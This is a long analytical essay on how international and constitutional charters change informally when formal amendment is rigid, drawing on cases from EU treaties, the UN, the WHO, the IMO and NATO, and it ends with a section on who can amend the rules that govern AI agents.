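A separate treaty often needs separate bodies. The euro area's finance ministers govern the ESM and also meet as the Eurogroup, an informal EU body, to discuss economic policy. They decide on rescue loans in one role and on EU budget surveillance in the other, under different rules. In *Pringle*, the Court held that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights did not apply to states when they set up the ESM, because they were not implementing EU law. That made it harder for people to challenge cuts their governments made to qualify for a loan. In 2016, however, the Court ruled that the Commission must respect the Charter even when it works for the ESM.

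Parliaments also lose influence. National parliaments have to approve a side treaty, but they can usually only accept or reject a finished text. The European Parliament had no vote on the decisions of Schengen's Executive Committee. Under the Fiscal Compact, the European Parliament's president "may be invited to be heard" at euro area summits, and the Parliament gets a report afterwards. In the ESM, the German government needs the Bundestag's approval before it can support a new loan, but few other national parliaments have such a strong right. The European Parliament has more influence over enhanced cooperation, because it can refuse its consent before the group starts.

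Outsiders may later come under pressure to join on terms they did not help write, though the pressure varies a good deal. According to the Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank, Croatia joined the Fiscal Compact in 2018 and the Czech Republic in 2019, but neither used the euro at the time, and they accepted only the part about summits and parliamentary meetings. A country that joined the Ukraine loan late would have to help guarantee money the EU had already lent.

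States that stay out of a side agreement also cannot always join only the parts they like. The United Kingdom kept its own border checks after 1999 but wanted to take part in Frontex, the EU's border agency. The Council refused, and in 2007 the EU's court upheld the refusal because Frontex built on Schengen border rules that the United Kingdom had chosen not to accept.

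## Whether rigid amendment rules cause informal change

Many lawyers think that informal change usually happens as it did with the Fiscal Compact, when supporters of a blocked amendment find another way to make the change. Marshfield (2019), in *The People and Their Constitutions*, attributes this view to the dominant American theories, in which change through courts and ordinary laws is mostly a by-product of barriers to amendment.

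As an argument, the claim has three premises:

1. Circumstances change, so members come to want different rules.
2. A rigid amendment rule stops them from changing the text.
3. Members who can't change the text get what they want informally.

If all three are true, the more rigid of two charters facing similar demand for change should change more by informal means. Abstention in the UN Security Council fits this prediction poorly, because nobody had tried to amend the voting rule before permanent members began to abstain.

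### Where the demand comes from

Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, assumed the first premise. He reasoned that every constitution needs regular modification, so if one lasts a long time with few amendments, someone must be revising it in another way, most likely the courts. He inferred this other revision, since he counted only formal amendments.

Demand for amendment also varies widely between charters. American state constitutions average 1.3 amendments a year, according to Marshfield, more than ten times the federal rate. They are easier to amend, but many also contain detailed policies, such as debt limits and bans on lotteries, which go out of date faster than a word like "peace". The amendment rule also affects demand. Where amendment is easy, politicians can propose a change whenever they dislike a constitutional rule, whereas members of a rigid charter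 seldom draft amendments they expect to fail. Counting failed proposals would therefore miss much of the demand that a rigid rule blocks.

### How far the rule controls the text

To test the second premise, Lutz examined all amendments in the fifty American states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Constitutions with harder amendment procedures had fewer amendments per year, and longer constitutions had more. An equation combining the two factors predicted rates close to the actual rates.

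*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (Ginsburg and Melton 2015) found no such effect in 790 past and present constitutions. Features of the amendment rule were never statistically significant, and their estimated effects were often the opposite of what was expected. How often a country had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor. Ginsburg and Melton used this rate to measure "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable.

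*The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* cites a ranking that puts the German and Japanese constitutions in the hardest group to amend. Yet Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times since 1949, while Japan's went unamended for its first 75 years.

A past amendment rate is a poor measure of attitudes toward amendment. The United States never amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, but doing so required the consent of all thirteen states. Countries also often carry an old amendment rule into a new constitution, so what looks like the effect of culture may partly be the effect of the rule. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, avoided this problem by using indices of national culture instead of past amendment rates, for up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They found more amendments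 in individualistic societies and fewer in societies that avoid uncertainty.

In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021), who developed the theory of veto players, attributes Ginsburg and Melton's null result to their method. He objects that they included dictatorships, where governments may ignore the constitution, and gave trivial amendments the same weight as major ones. Using a country's past amendment rate to predict its present one also tends to hide the effect of anything that influenced both.

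His own index adds up the share of votes an amendment needs in each body that must approve it, with small adjustments. A simple majority in one chamber scores 0.5, and the 94 democracies in his sample ranged from 0.5 to 1.51. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity went with a fall of about a third of a standard deviation in amendment frequency, so rigidity accounts for roughly 11% of the variation in frequency between countries.

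Tsebelis extends the test to 103 democracies in a later book chapter, *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*. His linear estimate implies that a country with a rigidity score of 0.5 amends its constitution in about 36% of years, compared with about 8% for a score of 1.5. He argues that high rigidity makes amendments rare while low rigidity only permits them, so amendment rates should vary more among flexible constitutions. The data support this for significant amendments, but when he counts all amendments, the difference in spread could be due to chance.

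The second premise therefore holds reasonably well for democracies, though less strongly than lawyers tend to assume. Unanimity among states is far outside the range these studies cover. For example, adding 0.5 for each of the EU's 27 national parliaments would give a score of 13.5. The studies also can't test the third premise, because none of them counted informal changes.

### Where blocked demand goes

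The people who enact a legal text can usually correct a court that reads it in a way they dislike. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) examines how judges interpret a text when they believe such correction is no longer possible. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that the US Supreme Court had often overruled its own constitutional decisions because "correction through legislative action is practically impossible" (quoted in Epstein 2015). State courts, by contrast, have cited their flexible amendment rules as grounds for judicial restraint, according to Marshfield in *Amendment Creep*. Both kinds of court reason as the third premise predicts, although judges may cite the amendment rule to justify a decision they reached for other reasons.

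The legislative veto, which lets a legislature cancel an agency's regulation without passing a new law, provides a closer comparison. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use it. An amendment to reverse the ruling had almost no chance, but Congress kept writing similar requirements into statutes, often requiring agencies to get a committee's approval. Agencies often complied because they needed the committee's goodwill. Many state courts also struck down legislative vetoes, but reformers in those states could propose amendments to restore them. Marshfield reports that South Dakota adopted one, which lets a joint committee suspend regulations, while voters in many other states rejected theirs. Similar demands thus led to an informal practice under the rigid federal rule and to votes on formal amendments in the states.

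Japan's government also reinterpreted its constitution after trying to amend it. In 2013 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed making the constitution easier to amend, but he dropped the plan. The next year his cabinet announced that the pacifist Article 9 allowed Japan, in limited circumstances, to help an ally under attack. The amendment rule was not the only obstacle to formal change, however, because by 2016 parties that favoured revision held the necessary two thirds of both chambers and still could not agree on an amendment to put to voters.

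### Counting informal change

Informal changes are harder to count than formal amendments because they may have no text or date. Arato points out that courts seldom admit to making them. The concept is also unsettled, and *Change Is the Only Constant* (2022) considers several possible definitions of an "unwritten amendment". One researcher might count decades of Security Council abstentions as a single change, while another might count each presidential ruling separately. Scholars also tend to look for informal change in famous constitutions with old texts, which makes it seem more typical of rigid constitutions.

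Marshfield has nevertheless counted informal changes made through litigation in the American states. Several of the states with the highest rates of formal amendment also had the most informal change. Brown (2018) offers some evidence to the contrary, finding that courts strike down more laws in states that rarely update their constitutions. But a court that strikes down a law may be enforcing an outdated text rather than giving it a new meaning.

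Differences in demand for change could explain Marshfield's result, which seems to refute the common claim. Suppose a flexible rule lets through half of the changes people want, a rigid rule lets through a tenth, and a third of the blocked changes happen informally under either rule.

| | Flexible, high demand | Rigid, low demand | Rigid, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes wanted | 60 | 10 | 60 |
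| Formal amendments | 30 | 1 | 6 |
| Informal changes | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| No change | 20 | 6 | 36 |

The flexible charter, with high demand for change, has more informal change than the rigid charter with low demand, even though rigidity pushes a larger share of demand into informal routes. Only comparing the two high-demand charters isolates the effect of the rule, and nobody has yet done this with real data.

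The same figures help reconcile Marshfield with the Center for the Study of Federalism's *State Constitutions*, which reports that state constitutions, unlike the federal one, generally change through formal amendment and revision. In the flexible charter, formal changes outnumber informal ones by three to one, but there are still many informal ones.

State courts can also change how they interpret their constitutions when the amendment rule stays the same. *State Constitutional Law*, a *Harvard Law Review* survey, describes how courts in Pennsylvania, Hawaii and Ohio now openly refuse to follow federal courts when interpreting their own state constitutions. Disagreement with federal judges probably explains this better than any difficulty in amending those constitutions.

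### Organizations with easier rules

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees a convention on safety at sea. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted it. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that number, mainly because governments were slow to respond. In 1974 the parties wrote a new convention that included the stalled amendments and, for most of the technical rules, treated silence as acceptance. An amendment to those rules now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. A state that objects in time is not bound by the amendment.

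This procedure, called tacit acceptance, works quickly. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in March 1987 with its bow doors open, the IMO adopted rules on monitoring ships' doors in April 1988, and they took effect in October 1989. But governments still use informal means. The IMO regularly issues "unified interpretations" of vague phrases in the convention, because agreeing on what a phrase means is often simpler than rewriting it. Tacit acceptance doesn't apply to the IMO's own charter, whose amendments need acceptance by two thirds of the members. An amendment adopted in 1993 to enlarge the IMO's governing council took nine years to come into force.

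The World Health Organization (WHO) is a better comparison with the UN. Two thirds of its members can amend its constitution, and no state has a veto. Yet most of the amendments in force only enlarged its Executive Board, which has grown from 18 members to 34. In 1965 the World Health Assembly adopted an amendment that would have let it suspend or exclude members that practised racial discrimination, but too few states accepted it. The amendment was less urgent because the Assembly had already suspended South Africa's voting rights in 1964 under a vague clause covering "exceptional circumstances".

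The WHO has also acted first and obtained the legal power later. During the SARS outbreak of 2003 it advised travellers to avoid Toronto and several other places, although its health regulations gave it no express power to do so. The World Health Assembly added that power in 2005. The regulations were fairly easy to amend, since they bind every member that does not opt out in time, but the WHO had to respond to the outbreak before an amendment could be made.

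These organizations don't clearly show less informal change than the UN, though nobody has counted it systematically. The IMO's experience suggests that an easier amendment rule reduces the need for workarounds when the subject is technical and governments delay out of inertia. It probably helps less when governments disagree.

### Informal change in years of frequent amendment

EU treaty amendments have always required unanimity, but governments made only minor amendments for nearly three decades, then five major ones between 1987 and 2009, and almost none since. The EU also had more members during the busiest period than during the quiet one before it. Since the rule was the same throughout, it can't explain these differences by itself.

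Informal change continued in all three periods. Desmond Dinan writes in *From Treaty Revision to Treaty Revision* that the European Community changed appreciably before the mid-1980s through agreements between governments. He cites the Luxembourg compromise, the decision to hold direct elections to the Parliament, and successive enlargements. Of these, only the Luxembourg compromise is clearly informal change, because the treaty provided for direct elections and new members. Even in the 1990s, when treaty revisions were under way every few years, governments made the Ioannina compromise on blocking minorities, and the Parliament began its hearings for Commission nominees.

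Governments sometimes choose formal amendment even when informal change is possible. In 1984 Margaret Thatcher proposed that the governments start using the majority votes that the original treaty already allowed. They chose the Single European Act instead. Dinan points out that informal agreements between governments lack legal protection and can be hard to reach.

Informal law-making has also grown in international law, where no single state can stop others from making a new treaty. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) found that states deposited about 35 new multilateral treaties with the UN in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s and none from 2011 to 2013. Over the same years, governments increasingly used networks of regulators, non-binding guidelines and forums such as the G20. Pauwelyn and his colleagues list several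 possible reasons, including the number of treaties already in force and changes in what governments prefer, but concede that it is hard to prove which matters most.

### Strauss's challenge

Strauss argues more radically in *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* that, at least since the first decades of the United States, its constitutional order would look little different without a formal amendment process. For instance, too few states ratified the child labour amendment that Congress proposed in 1924, but in 1941 the Supreme Court let Congress regulate child labour anyway. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, yet southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. If formal amendments matter this little, making them easier would not reduce informal change much.

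The main weakness of this argument is that Strauss's evidence comes from a country with a very rigid rule. A federal amendment normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Few proposals can win that much support until most of the country already agrees with them, and by then practice has often changed. A rigid rule would therefore produce roughly the pattern he describes, so the pattern is weak evidence about countries where a bare majority can amend the constitution.

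Some changes also require an amendment. The UN, for example, could not have enlarged the Security Council by interpretation. Marshfield, summarizing research on the states, notes that amendment lets voters overrule their courts and gives major reforms greater legitimacy than interpretation can. John Dinan (2026) adds that some state amendments on rights aim to give judges a firmer textual basis for their rulings, so amendment and interpretation can support each other.

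Strauss is more convincing on enforcement. Although the Fifteenth Amendment changed the text completely, it had very little effect on conduct for almost a century because the officials who ran elections in the South did not accept it.

### Charters that froze or fell

The third premise seems more plausible than it should because charters that failed to adapt tend to disappear. Anyone who studies only the charters still in force will therefore mostly find ones that adapted. The conference paper *American Reconstitution* argues that constitutional regimes collapse when they cannot adjust to technological, economic and demographic change. Zachary Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated in 2009 that half of all national constitutions last no more than 19 years, and that flexible ones tend to last longer.

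The Articles of Confederation are a clear case of abandonment. Congress could not tax, so it twice asked the states to let it collect a duty on imports. Rhode Island blocked the first request in 1782, and New York in effect blocked the second in 1786. Congress found no informal substitute, because neither a broad reading of the Articles nor a change in practice could make merchants pay. In 1787 a convention wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it. Rhode Island did not ratify until 1790, after the new government had begun operating without it.

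In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, paralysis lasted much longer. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles could get round this by holding parliament as a "confederation", which could decide by majority. But neighbouring powers benefited from the paralysis and paid deputies to use their veto. Parliament abolished the veto in 1791, and by 1795 those neighbours had divided up the whole country.

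The World Trade Organization has partly adapted to the loss of its Appellate Body. The United States caused that loss by blocking new appointments, which require consensus. In 2020 the EU and a group of other members set up their own appeals process under an existing arbitration clause. It works for disputes between participants, but the United States has not joined, and a country that loses a case against a non-participant can still appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

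### When blocked demand leads to adaptation

Rigidity is one of several causes of informal change. It makes important amendments rarer, and in cases like the Fiscal Compact it clearly led governments to use another route. But vague wording, emergencies and assertive courts also produce informal change under flexible rules. Rigidity probably increases the share of change that is informal more than it increases the total amount of informal change, because many of the changes it blocks are never made informally either.

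Whether a blocked demand leads to informal change depends largely on whether its supporters can act without the holdout. For example, Security Council members could count abstentions differently on their own authority, and 25 governments could limit their own deficits. Informal change is also more likely if the wording leaves room for a new reading and the holdout loses little by accepting it.

When supporters of a change need the holdout, reform usually stalls as long as members gain more by staying in the body than by leaving it. They leave or replace it when they can do its work elsewhere without losing too much. Nine American states could form a working union without Rhode Island. UN members who want a different Security Council can't do the same, because a new council without the five permanent members would lack the states whose cooperation it most needed.

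## When informal change is lawful and who loses by it

James Madison admitted in the *Federalist* that letting nine American states replace the Articles of Confederation broke the Articles' unanimity rule, but he argued that it would be absurd to let one state block the other twelve. A Rhode Islander could have replied that the state had joined on the understanding that the Articles could not be changed without its consent. Lawyers still make much the same arguments about informal change.

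### The argument from consent

The case against informal change has three premises:

1. A treaty creates duties for a state only because the state agreed to them.
2. A state that joins a charter agrees to its text and to the procedure for changing that text.
3. An informal change gives members different duties without using that procedure.

If all three are true, an informal change doesn't bind a member that never agreed to it. Helfer (2004), in *Constitutional Analogies in the International Legal System*, explains that few people ask why a state should obey duties that haven't changed since it ratified, because it agreed to them. But when duties develop in institutions that no single state controls, obeying them may clash with what people at home want, and the original ratification becomes a weak reason to obey.

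Members already have duties they voted against, which challenges the premise that they are bound only by what they have agreed to. For example, an amendment to the UN Charter can bind a state that opposed it. The usual defence is that the state accepted this possibility when it joined. That defence works only if consent can be general and given long before anyone knows what it will cover. Supporters of informal change can then claim the same kind of consent.

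Members probably agreed to more than a text and an amendment procedure. *Treaties of a Particular Type* (2016) examines the International Court of Justice's view that founding charters are treaties of a special kind. The Court explained in 1996 that such treaties create new bodies with some autonomy and entrust them with common goals. A state that signs one can hardly expect those bodies to seek its consent every time they interpret an unclear term.

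If all the members agree to a new reading of a treaty without following the amendment procedure, they have still consented as states, only less formally. But a foreign ministry may have agreed to a reading that its parliament, which had to approve the original treaty, never saw. Requiring the formal procedure therefore protects parliaments more than it protects states.

Even if the argument is sound, it frees only the members that disagreed. That can work for a budget rule that each state applies at home, but not for a voting rule, because the Security Council can't treat the same abstention as a veto for Argentina and as no obstacle for France. Either the dissenter holds everyone to the old rule, or the others impose the new one on the dissenter.

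### The argument from adaptation

The case for informal change also starts from consent:

1. Members agreed to a charter's purposes, to organs with some discretion and to the ordinary rules of interpretation, as well as to its text.
2. A charter that can't adapt will fail those purposes.
3. A member that dislikes a new reading can object.

On this view, a member that stayed silent, or that objected and failed to persuade the others, has no good grounds for complaint. The argument works well for small gaps. Arsanjani notes that the UN Charter makes no provision for observers from non-member states, but such states have kept permanent observer missions at the UN since 1946. The UN's lawyers later concluded that these missions had the legal immunities they needed for their work. No member lost anything, and few would have wanted to amend the Charter just to provide for the missions.

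The appeal to the charter's purposes is much weaker for larger changes, because almost any measure can be defended as serving international peace and security. Members also agreed to pursue that goal by particular means, so a state that joined because it had a veto did not agree to every means of pursuing it.

The need to adapt doesn't establish who has the authority to do it. A government can reasonably prefer a body that does too little to one that acts against that government's will. The members that call adaptation urgent would also often gain from it.

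If an objection could stop an informal change, the holdout would have its veto back. An objection without that power can still make the majority give reasons, preserve a claim for a later court case, and prevent anyone from treating silence as acceptance. These effects are the best answer to the concern that a right to object is worth little without a veto, as it seemed to be when Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban on returning Russia's assets and lost.

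The two arguments differ mainly over how much the members accepted when they joined. The consent argument seems stronger when the wording is precise and the change removes a protection that a member relied on, and the adaptation argument seems stronger when the wording is loose and the change gives an organ another way to do a job it already had. Many disputes fall between these cases, and a few have reached courts.

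### Equal pay and the missed deadline

Gabrielle Defrenne, an air hostess with the Belgian airline Sabena, earned less than male cabin stewards who did identical work. She sued for the difference in pay over the three years from February 1963. Article 119 of the treaty founding the European Economic Community required the member states to ensure equal pay by 1 January 1962. But on 30 December 1961 all six governments adopted a resolution postponing the deadline to the end of 1964, and several missed the new date too.

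The European Court of Justice held in *Defrenne v Sabena* (1976) that the resolution had not moved the deadline, because the treaty "can only be modified by means of the amendment procedure". That procedure, set out in Article 236 (quoted in Piçarra, *Are there Substantive Limits to the Amendment of the Treaties*), required a conference to settle amendments by common accord and every state to ratify them, so the agreement of all six governments was not enough. Under general treaty law, by contrast, a later agreement among all the parties would have been hard to disregard.

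The Court didn't explain why Community law should be stricter, but the facts suggest a reason, since the governments were postponing a right that belonged to someone else. The judges also refused to treat years of delay as evidence of what Article 119 meant, because that would risk raising a violation to "the status of a principle of interpretation".

The governments had failed to change the treaty, but their delay left most women with claims from that period in much the same position as if they had succeeded. Ireland and the United Kingdom warned the Court about the cost of back pay, and Ireland estimated that equal pay would add about 5% to wage bills in manufacturing. The Court then ruled that workers could not rely on Article 119 to claim pay for any period before its judgment unless they had already started a claim. It reasoned that the conduct of several governments, and the Commission's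 failure to sue them, had led employers to continue unlawful practices. Defrenne kept her claim, but women in the six original states who had not yet started one lost claims that might have gone back to 1962.

### Human rights and the gap-filling clause

In 1994 the Council asked whether the European Community could join the European Convention on Human Rights. No article gave the Community a general power to do so, and the Council suggested Article 235. This clause let the Council act unanimously when one of the Community's objectives required action and the treaty had not provided the necessary power. The Council had already used it to start environmental and regional policies.

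In *Opinion 2/94* (1996), the European Court of Justice held that the Community could not join the European Convention on Human Rights without a treaty amendment. The Court accepted that the Community had to respect human rights, but reasoned that joining would bring it into a separate international system with its own court, which was a change of "constitutional significance". The clause could fill a gap in the treaty's structure but could not alter that structure, even if every government voted to use it. Masło (2024) also regards accession as a fundamental change, because the EU's legal order would have to absorb all the case law of the European Court of Human Rights.

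The principle is sensible, since a unanimous Council could otherwise rewrite the treaty without national ratification. But the Court gave no way to measure constitutional significance. It also had a stake in the outcome, because accession would have allowed another court to review its work.

The formal route has been slow, and thirty years after the first opinion the EU still has not joined the convention. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, requires it to join. But in 2014 the Court found the draft accession agreement incompatible with the EU treaties, and *Constitutional moment acceding to the ECHR or not* explains that the EU can't join until the agreement or the treaties are revised.

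### NATO's new task

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide a different question, whether a government could agree to a new reading of a treaty without asking its parliament. The core of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty is Article 5, on defending a member that is attacked. In April 1999 NATO's leaders approved a strategic concept that also provided for "crisis response operations", military missions when no member has been attacked. The PDS, a left-wing party in the Bundestag, argued that this amended the treaty and so required parliament's consent.

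The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) conceded that the operations were "an important expansion of NATO's tasks" which the treaty had not implied. It also noted that NATO's 1991 concept had confirmed that the members' rights and obligations were unchanged, and that the new one left this out. It still found no amendment, because the new concept was general and had no ratification clause, no member had to take part in a crisis operation, and the members would decide on each operation by consensus. The court would infer an amendment only from a sufficiently clear conflict with the treaty, so any doubt favoured the government.

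The judges admitted that governments could bring about "a gradual change of the content of the Treaty" in this way. But they thought the Bundestag had enough means to resist. It could question ministers, refuse funding, pass a resolution asking for changes to the concept, or go to court. Above all, the government could not send troops abroad without the Bundestag's approval. The government would exceed its authority only if a new course broke with the essential structure of the treaty, or if the alliance no longer served peace.

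Sauer (2002), in *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, regretted that the court had missed a chance to strengthen parliament's role in the development of treaties. The court had been more divided in 1994, when four of its eight judges concluded that an earlier expansion of NATO's tasks did need parliament's consent. The government won that case only because the vote was tied.

Events that month also cast doubt on the Bundestag's power over troops. Six days before the judgment, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had tied the vote on sending soldiers to support the campaign in Afghanistan to a vote of confidence in his government. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control* argues that this denied the Bundestag and the public a serious debate. If members can refuse a deployment only by bringing down their own government, they have less control than the court assumed.

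The court's caution has a reasonable basis, however. In its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), the Federal Constitutional Court had already warned that giving the Bundestag a vote on more kinds of foreign policy acts would intrude on the executive's central powers. NATO had 19 members in 1999, and if every parliament had to approve every significant new reading of the treaty, adapting it informally would be nearly as hard as amending it. The Federal Constitutional Court (2007) rejected a similar claim about NATO's mission in Afghanistan.

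### Limits without a judge

UN organs seldom face a court. In a report for the Institute of International Law, Arsanjani found that some of their interpretations are de facto amendments, and that oversight of such interpretations is "practically nonexistent or ineffective". She proposed a resolution, but the Institute adopted a more cautious text, *Limits to Evolutive Interpretation of the Constituent Instruments of the Organizations* (2021).

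| Subject | Arsanjani's draft | The Institute's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment procedures | They may be "cumbersome and inefficient" | Their appropriate use helps keep charters coherent |
| The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation | No mention | They apply, taking account of the organization's own rules |
| What a new reading must fit | The charter's principles and its "evolving objects and purposes" | The charter, and in particular its object and purpose |
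| A reading that members generally accept | Organs and states should deem it lawful | They should presume it valid, unless the charter provides otherwise |

The last change matters most because an opponent can try to rebut a presumption, but can't dispute that a reading is lawful once the law deems it so. The resolution still doesn't require unanimity, so a few dissenting states can't defeat a reading that the rest accept. The resolution rules out any reading that violates a peremptory norm or fundamental human rights.

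The proposal is scholarly, and no UN organ has to follow it. The International Court of Justice can give an opinion only if an authorized body asks for one. The Court does sometimes find that an organization has gone too far. In 1996 it refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, because that question was outside the organization's powers. The deeper difficulty, according to Arsanjani, is that an organization's established practice counts in interpreting its charter, so each new reading can help to justify the next. She concludes that the real limits are political.

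### Who gains and who loses

Informal change tends to shift power from parliaments to governments, because ministers can agree on an interpretation at a summit but usually need a vote at home to amend the text. Parliaments lose less where they have another strong power over the same subject, such as control of its funding.

Courts, like other treaty organs, can gain at the expense of members. Helfer calls the European Court of Justice the "ambitious architect" of the EU's change from an ordinary treaty body into something close to a federation. The court relied heavily on doctrines that the treaty never stated, such as the supremacy of Community law. *Defrenne* itself was a bold reading. Article 119 was addressed to the member states, and the Commission, Ireland and the United Kingdom all argued that a worker could not use it against a private employer. The court held that she could. In the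 same judgment, it denied governments the power to change the treaty by agreement and gave the treaty an effect that several of them thought they had never accepted. A strict rule against informal change by members therefore doesn't stop informal change if the court that enforces the rule can still reinterpret the text.

Large members have advantages over small ones because they produce more of the practice and have more lawyers to watch what others do. In Arsanjani's account, a new reading of the UN Charter succeeded when most members accepted it, including a large portion of the permanent members. No particular small state had to consent.

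But small states have sometimes used informal change against large ones. Under Article 73 of the UN Charter, colonial powers are to develop "self-government" in their territories, but the article doesn't mention independence. In 1960 the General Assembly declared, by 89 votes to none, that all colonies had a right to independence. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine states that abstained. As permanent members of the Security Council, any of them could have blocked a Charter amendment to the same effect. Informal change thus favours whoever controls the organ that interprets the text, and in the Assembly that is the many small states.

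About three quarters of the UN's members joined after 1945. They had to accept the Charter as others had interpreted it and could not reopen those interpretations one by one. The usual defence of this is that they could study the practice before joining. That is fair when the practice is public and settled, but newcomers can't always tell whether it is. When the United Kingdom and Ireland joined the European Community in 1973, the older members had been neglecting Article 119 for eleven years. In *Defrenne*, the Court held that the article had bound the newcomers in full since the day they joined.

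Informal change can also hurt individuals, who aren't members of the organisation. The UN Security Council began a sanctions programme in 1999 and later required states to freeze the assets of named individuals under it. At first, these people could not appeal to an independent body. The UN's Secretary-General, its human rights commissioner and several Council members pressed for better safeguards, and in 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the sanctions list.

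### What makes a change easier to defend

An informal change is easier to defend if it happens in public, where parliaments can learn of it and question ministers. Presidents of the Security Council ruled on abstentions in open meetings, so later members could find the practice in the records. Private negotiations over EU laws are harder to defend on this ground, even though the final votes are public.

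Members also need a chance to object before others come to depend on the change, and someone should have to answer their objections. The ruling against Argentina and Egypt over Israel's admission made the practice on abstentions known to all other governments and gave them a chance to protest.

A change harms the losers less if members can undo it. The Federal Constitutional Court relied on this when it described the possible alteration of NATO's treaty basis as "reversible", and NATO did replace its 1999 concept in 2010 and the 2010 concept in 2022. But NATO decides by consensus, so a single member that likes a new task can block a return to the old position. Under a unanimity rule, an expiry date is a better safeguard than a general power to reverse, because the change ends unless everyone renews it. Even so, reversing a rule doesn't always repair its effects, as the case of the women who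 lost their back pay shows.

The equal-pay resolution also shows a gap in these tests. The governments all had a chance to object, and they set an end date for the delay, but the workers whose equal pay was delayed had no say. A change that takes something from people who had no part in the agreement needs a stronger justification than the consent of all the parties.

Amending the text later to confirm an informal practice can supply much of the missing consent, because it gives national parliaments a vote. The Maastricht Treaty did this when it confirmed the European Parliament's vote on new Commissions. But by then the practice may be so well established that refusing the amendment seems pointless. Seeking confirmation is also risky under a unanimity rule, because one member can block the amendment and the failure may then count against the practice, as the failed renegotiation did in *Plama*.

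## How charters for AI agents are formally amended

The UN Charter and the EU treaties specify which states must ratify an amendment. Rules for AI agents seldom specify whose consent is needed. A unanimity clause copied from a treaty would therefore leave unclear whether the agents, the companies that run them, or the people they work for must agree. In practice, much depends on who can edit the file that contains the rules.

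### A developer that revises its own document

Anthropic published a first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that the first version contained instructions for preventing harmful or unhelpful output, but that Claude struggled to apply them to new situations. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the replacement explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them at length. Storyboard18 reports that the company calls it a "living document", so it presumably expects to revise the text again.

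On the page for the current version of *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The document ranks above that guidance much as a national constitution ranks above ordinary laws. It isn't an agent charter, though, because it doesn't bind agents to one another. It also covers only the mainline models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it.

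A unanimity rule means very little when one company controls the charter's text. The company could require all its directors to approve a revision, but that would protect the directors by giving each of them a veto. Several Claude models and many people inside and outside Anthropic contributed to Claude's constitution. Their role was closer to consultation than to ratification, because they could influence the wording but not block it.

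If a developer wanted its model's consent to an amendment, the current model's answer would partly reflect the rules under revision, because training on the old text helped shape its dispositions. The next model could answer only after training on the new text had shaped it. States also judge amendments by values they formed under an existing treaty, but a treaty influences its members far less than training influences a model.

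### An operator that edits the rules

An operator, meaning whoever runs a group of agents, can put shared rules into every agent's instructions and change them between one run and the next. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, automated this kind of editing. They placed six agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model, on a grid of six squares by six. Two teams of three gathered wood, stone and gems for building projects. Every ten turns, a program called the Overseer removed the agent that had contributed least. After 40 turns the researchers scored the society:

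S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

P is progress on the projects, V is the share of agents still in the game, and C is the frequency of attacks and thefts. Each runs from 0 to 1, and S can't fall below zero. The Overseer removes four of the six agents whatever the rules are, so V can be at most one third and S at most 0.6.

A language model then rewrote the rules over 30 rounds. It worked on three populations of ten rule sets each, and every five rounds the best fifth of each population moved to a neighbouring one. The final rule set scored 0.556. A set that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote with knowledge of the objective scored 0.332, and a short human-written set about being helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249. Rules that required agents to sabotage the other team scored zero.

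The largest gains came from specific instructions. The best score rose from 0.254 in round 11 to 0.517 in round 18, after the search had added a rule on choosing which resource to pursue. It reached 0.577 in round 23 with a rule that agents must deposit what they are carrying before doing anything else. That score came from only two runs. The average over ten runs, including those two, was lower, at 0.556, probably because the winning score in any search is partly due to luck.

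An author that needs nobody's consent can therefore try one text after another and keep whichever scores best. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, decision costs almost disappear, while the agents bear all the external costs of rules that someone else chose. The agents had no vote, so the experiment wasn't designed to test whether they would have accepted the rules. A high score also doesn't mean that all the agents did well, since the Overseer still removed four of them.

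With a single operator, only the operator's consent counts. If several companies' agents share a set of rules, unanimity would most naturally mean that every company must agree, just as every state must agree to amend a treaty that requires unanimity. A company running fifty agents would have the same veto as a company running one. If the clause counted agents instead, the first company would have fifty votes but would still need only one to block a change.

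### Agents that vote on amendments

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let agents write their own rules. Their experiment compared groups with no constitution, groups that started with a blank one and amended it by voting, and groups given a fixed one produced by the kind of search that Kumar and colleagues used. There were again six agents in two teams, all running GPT-OSS-120B, and the Overseer again removed one agent every ten turns.

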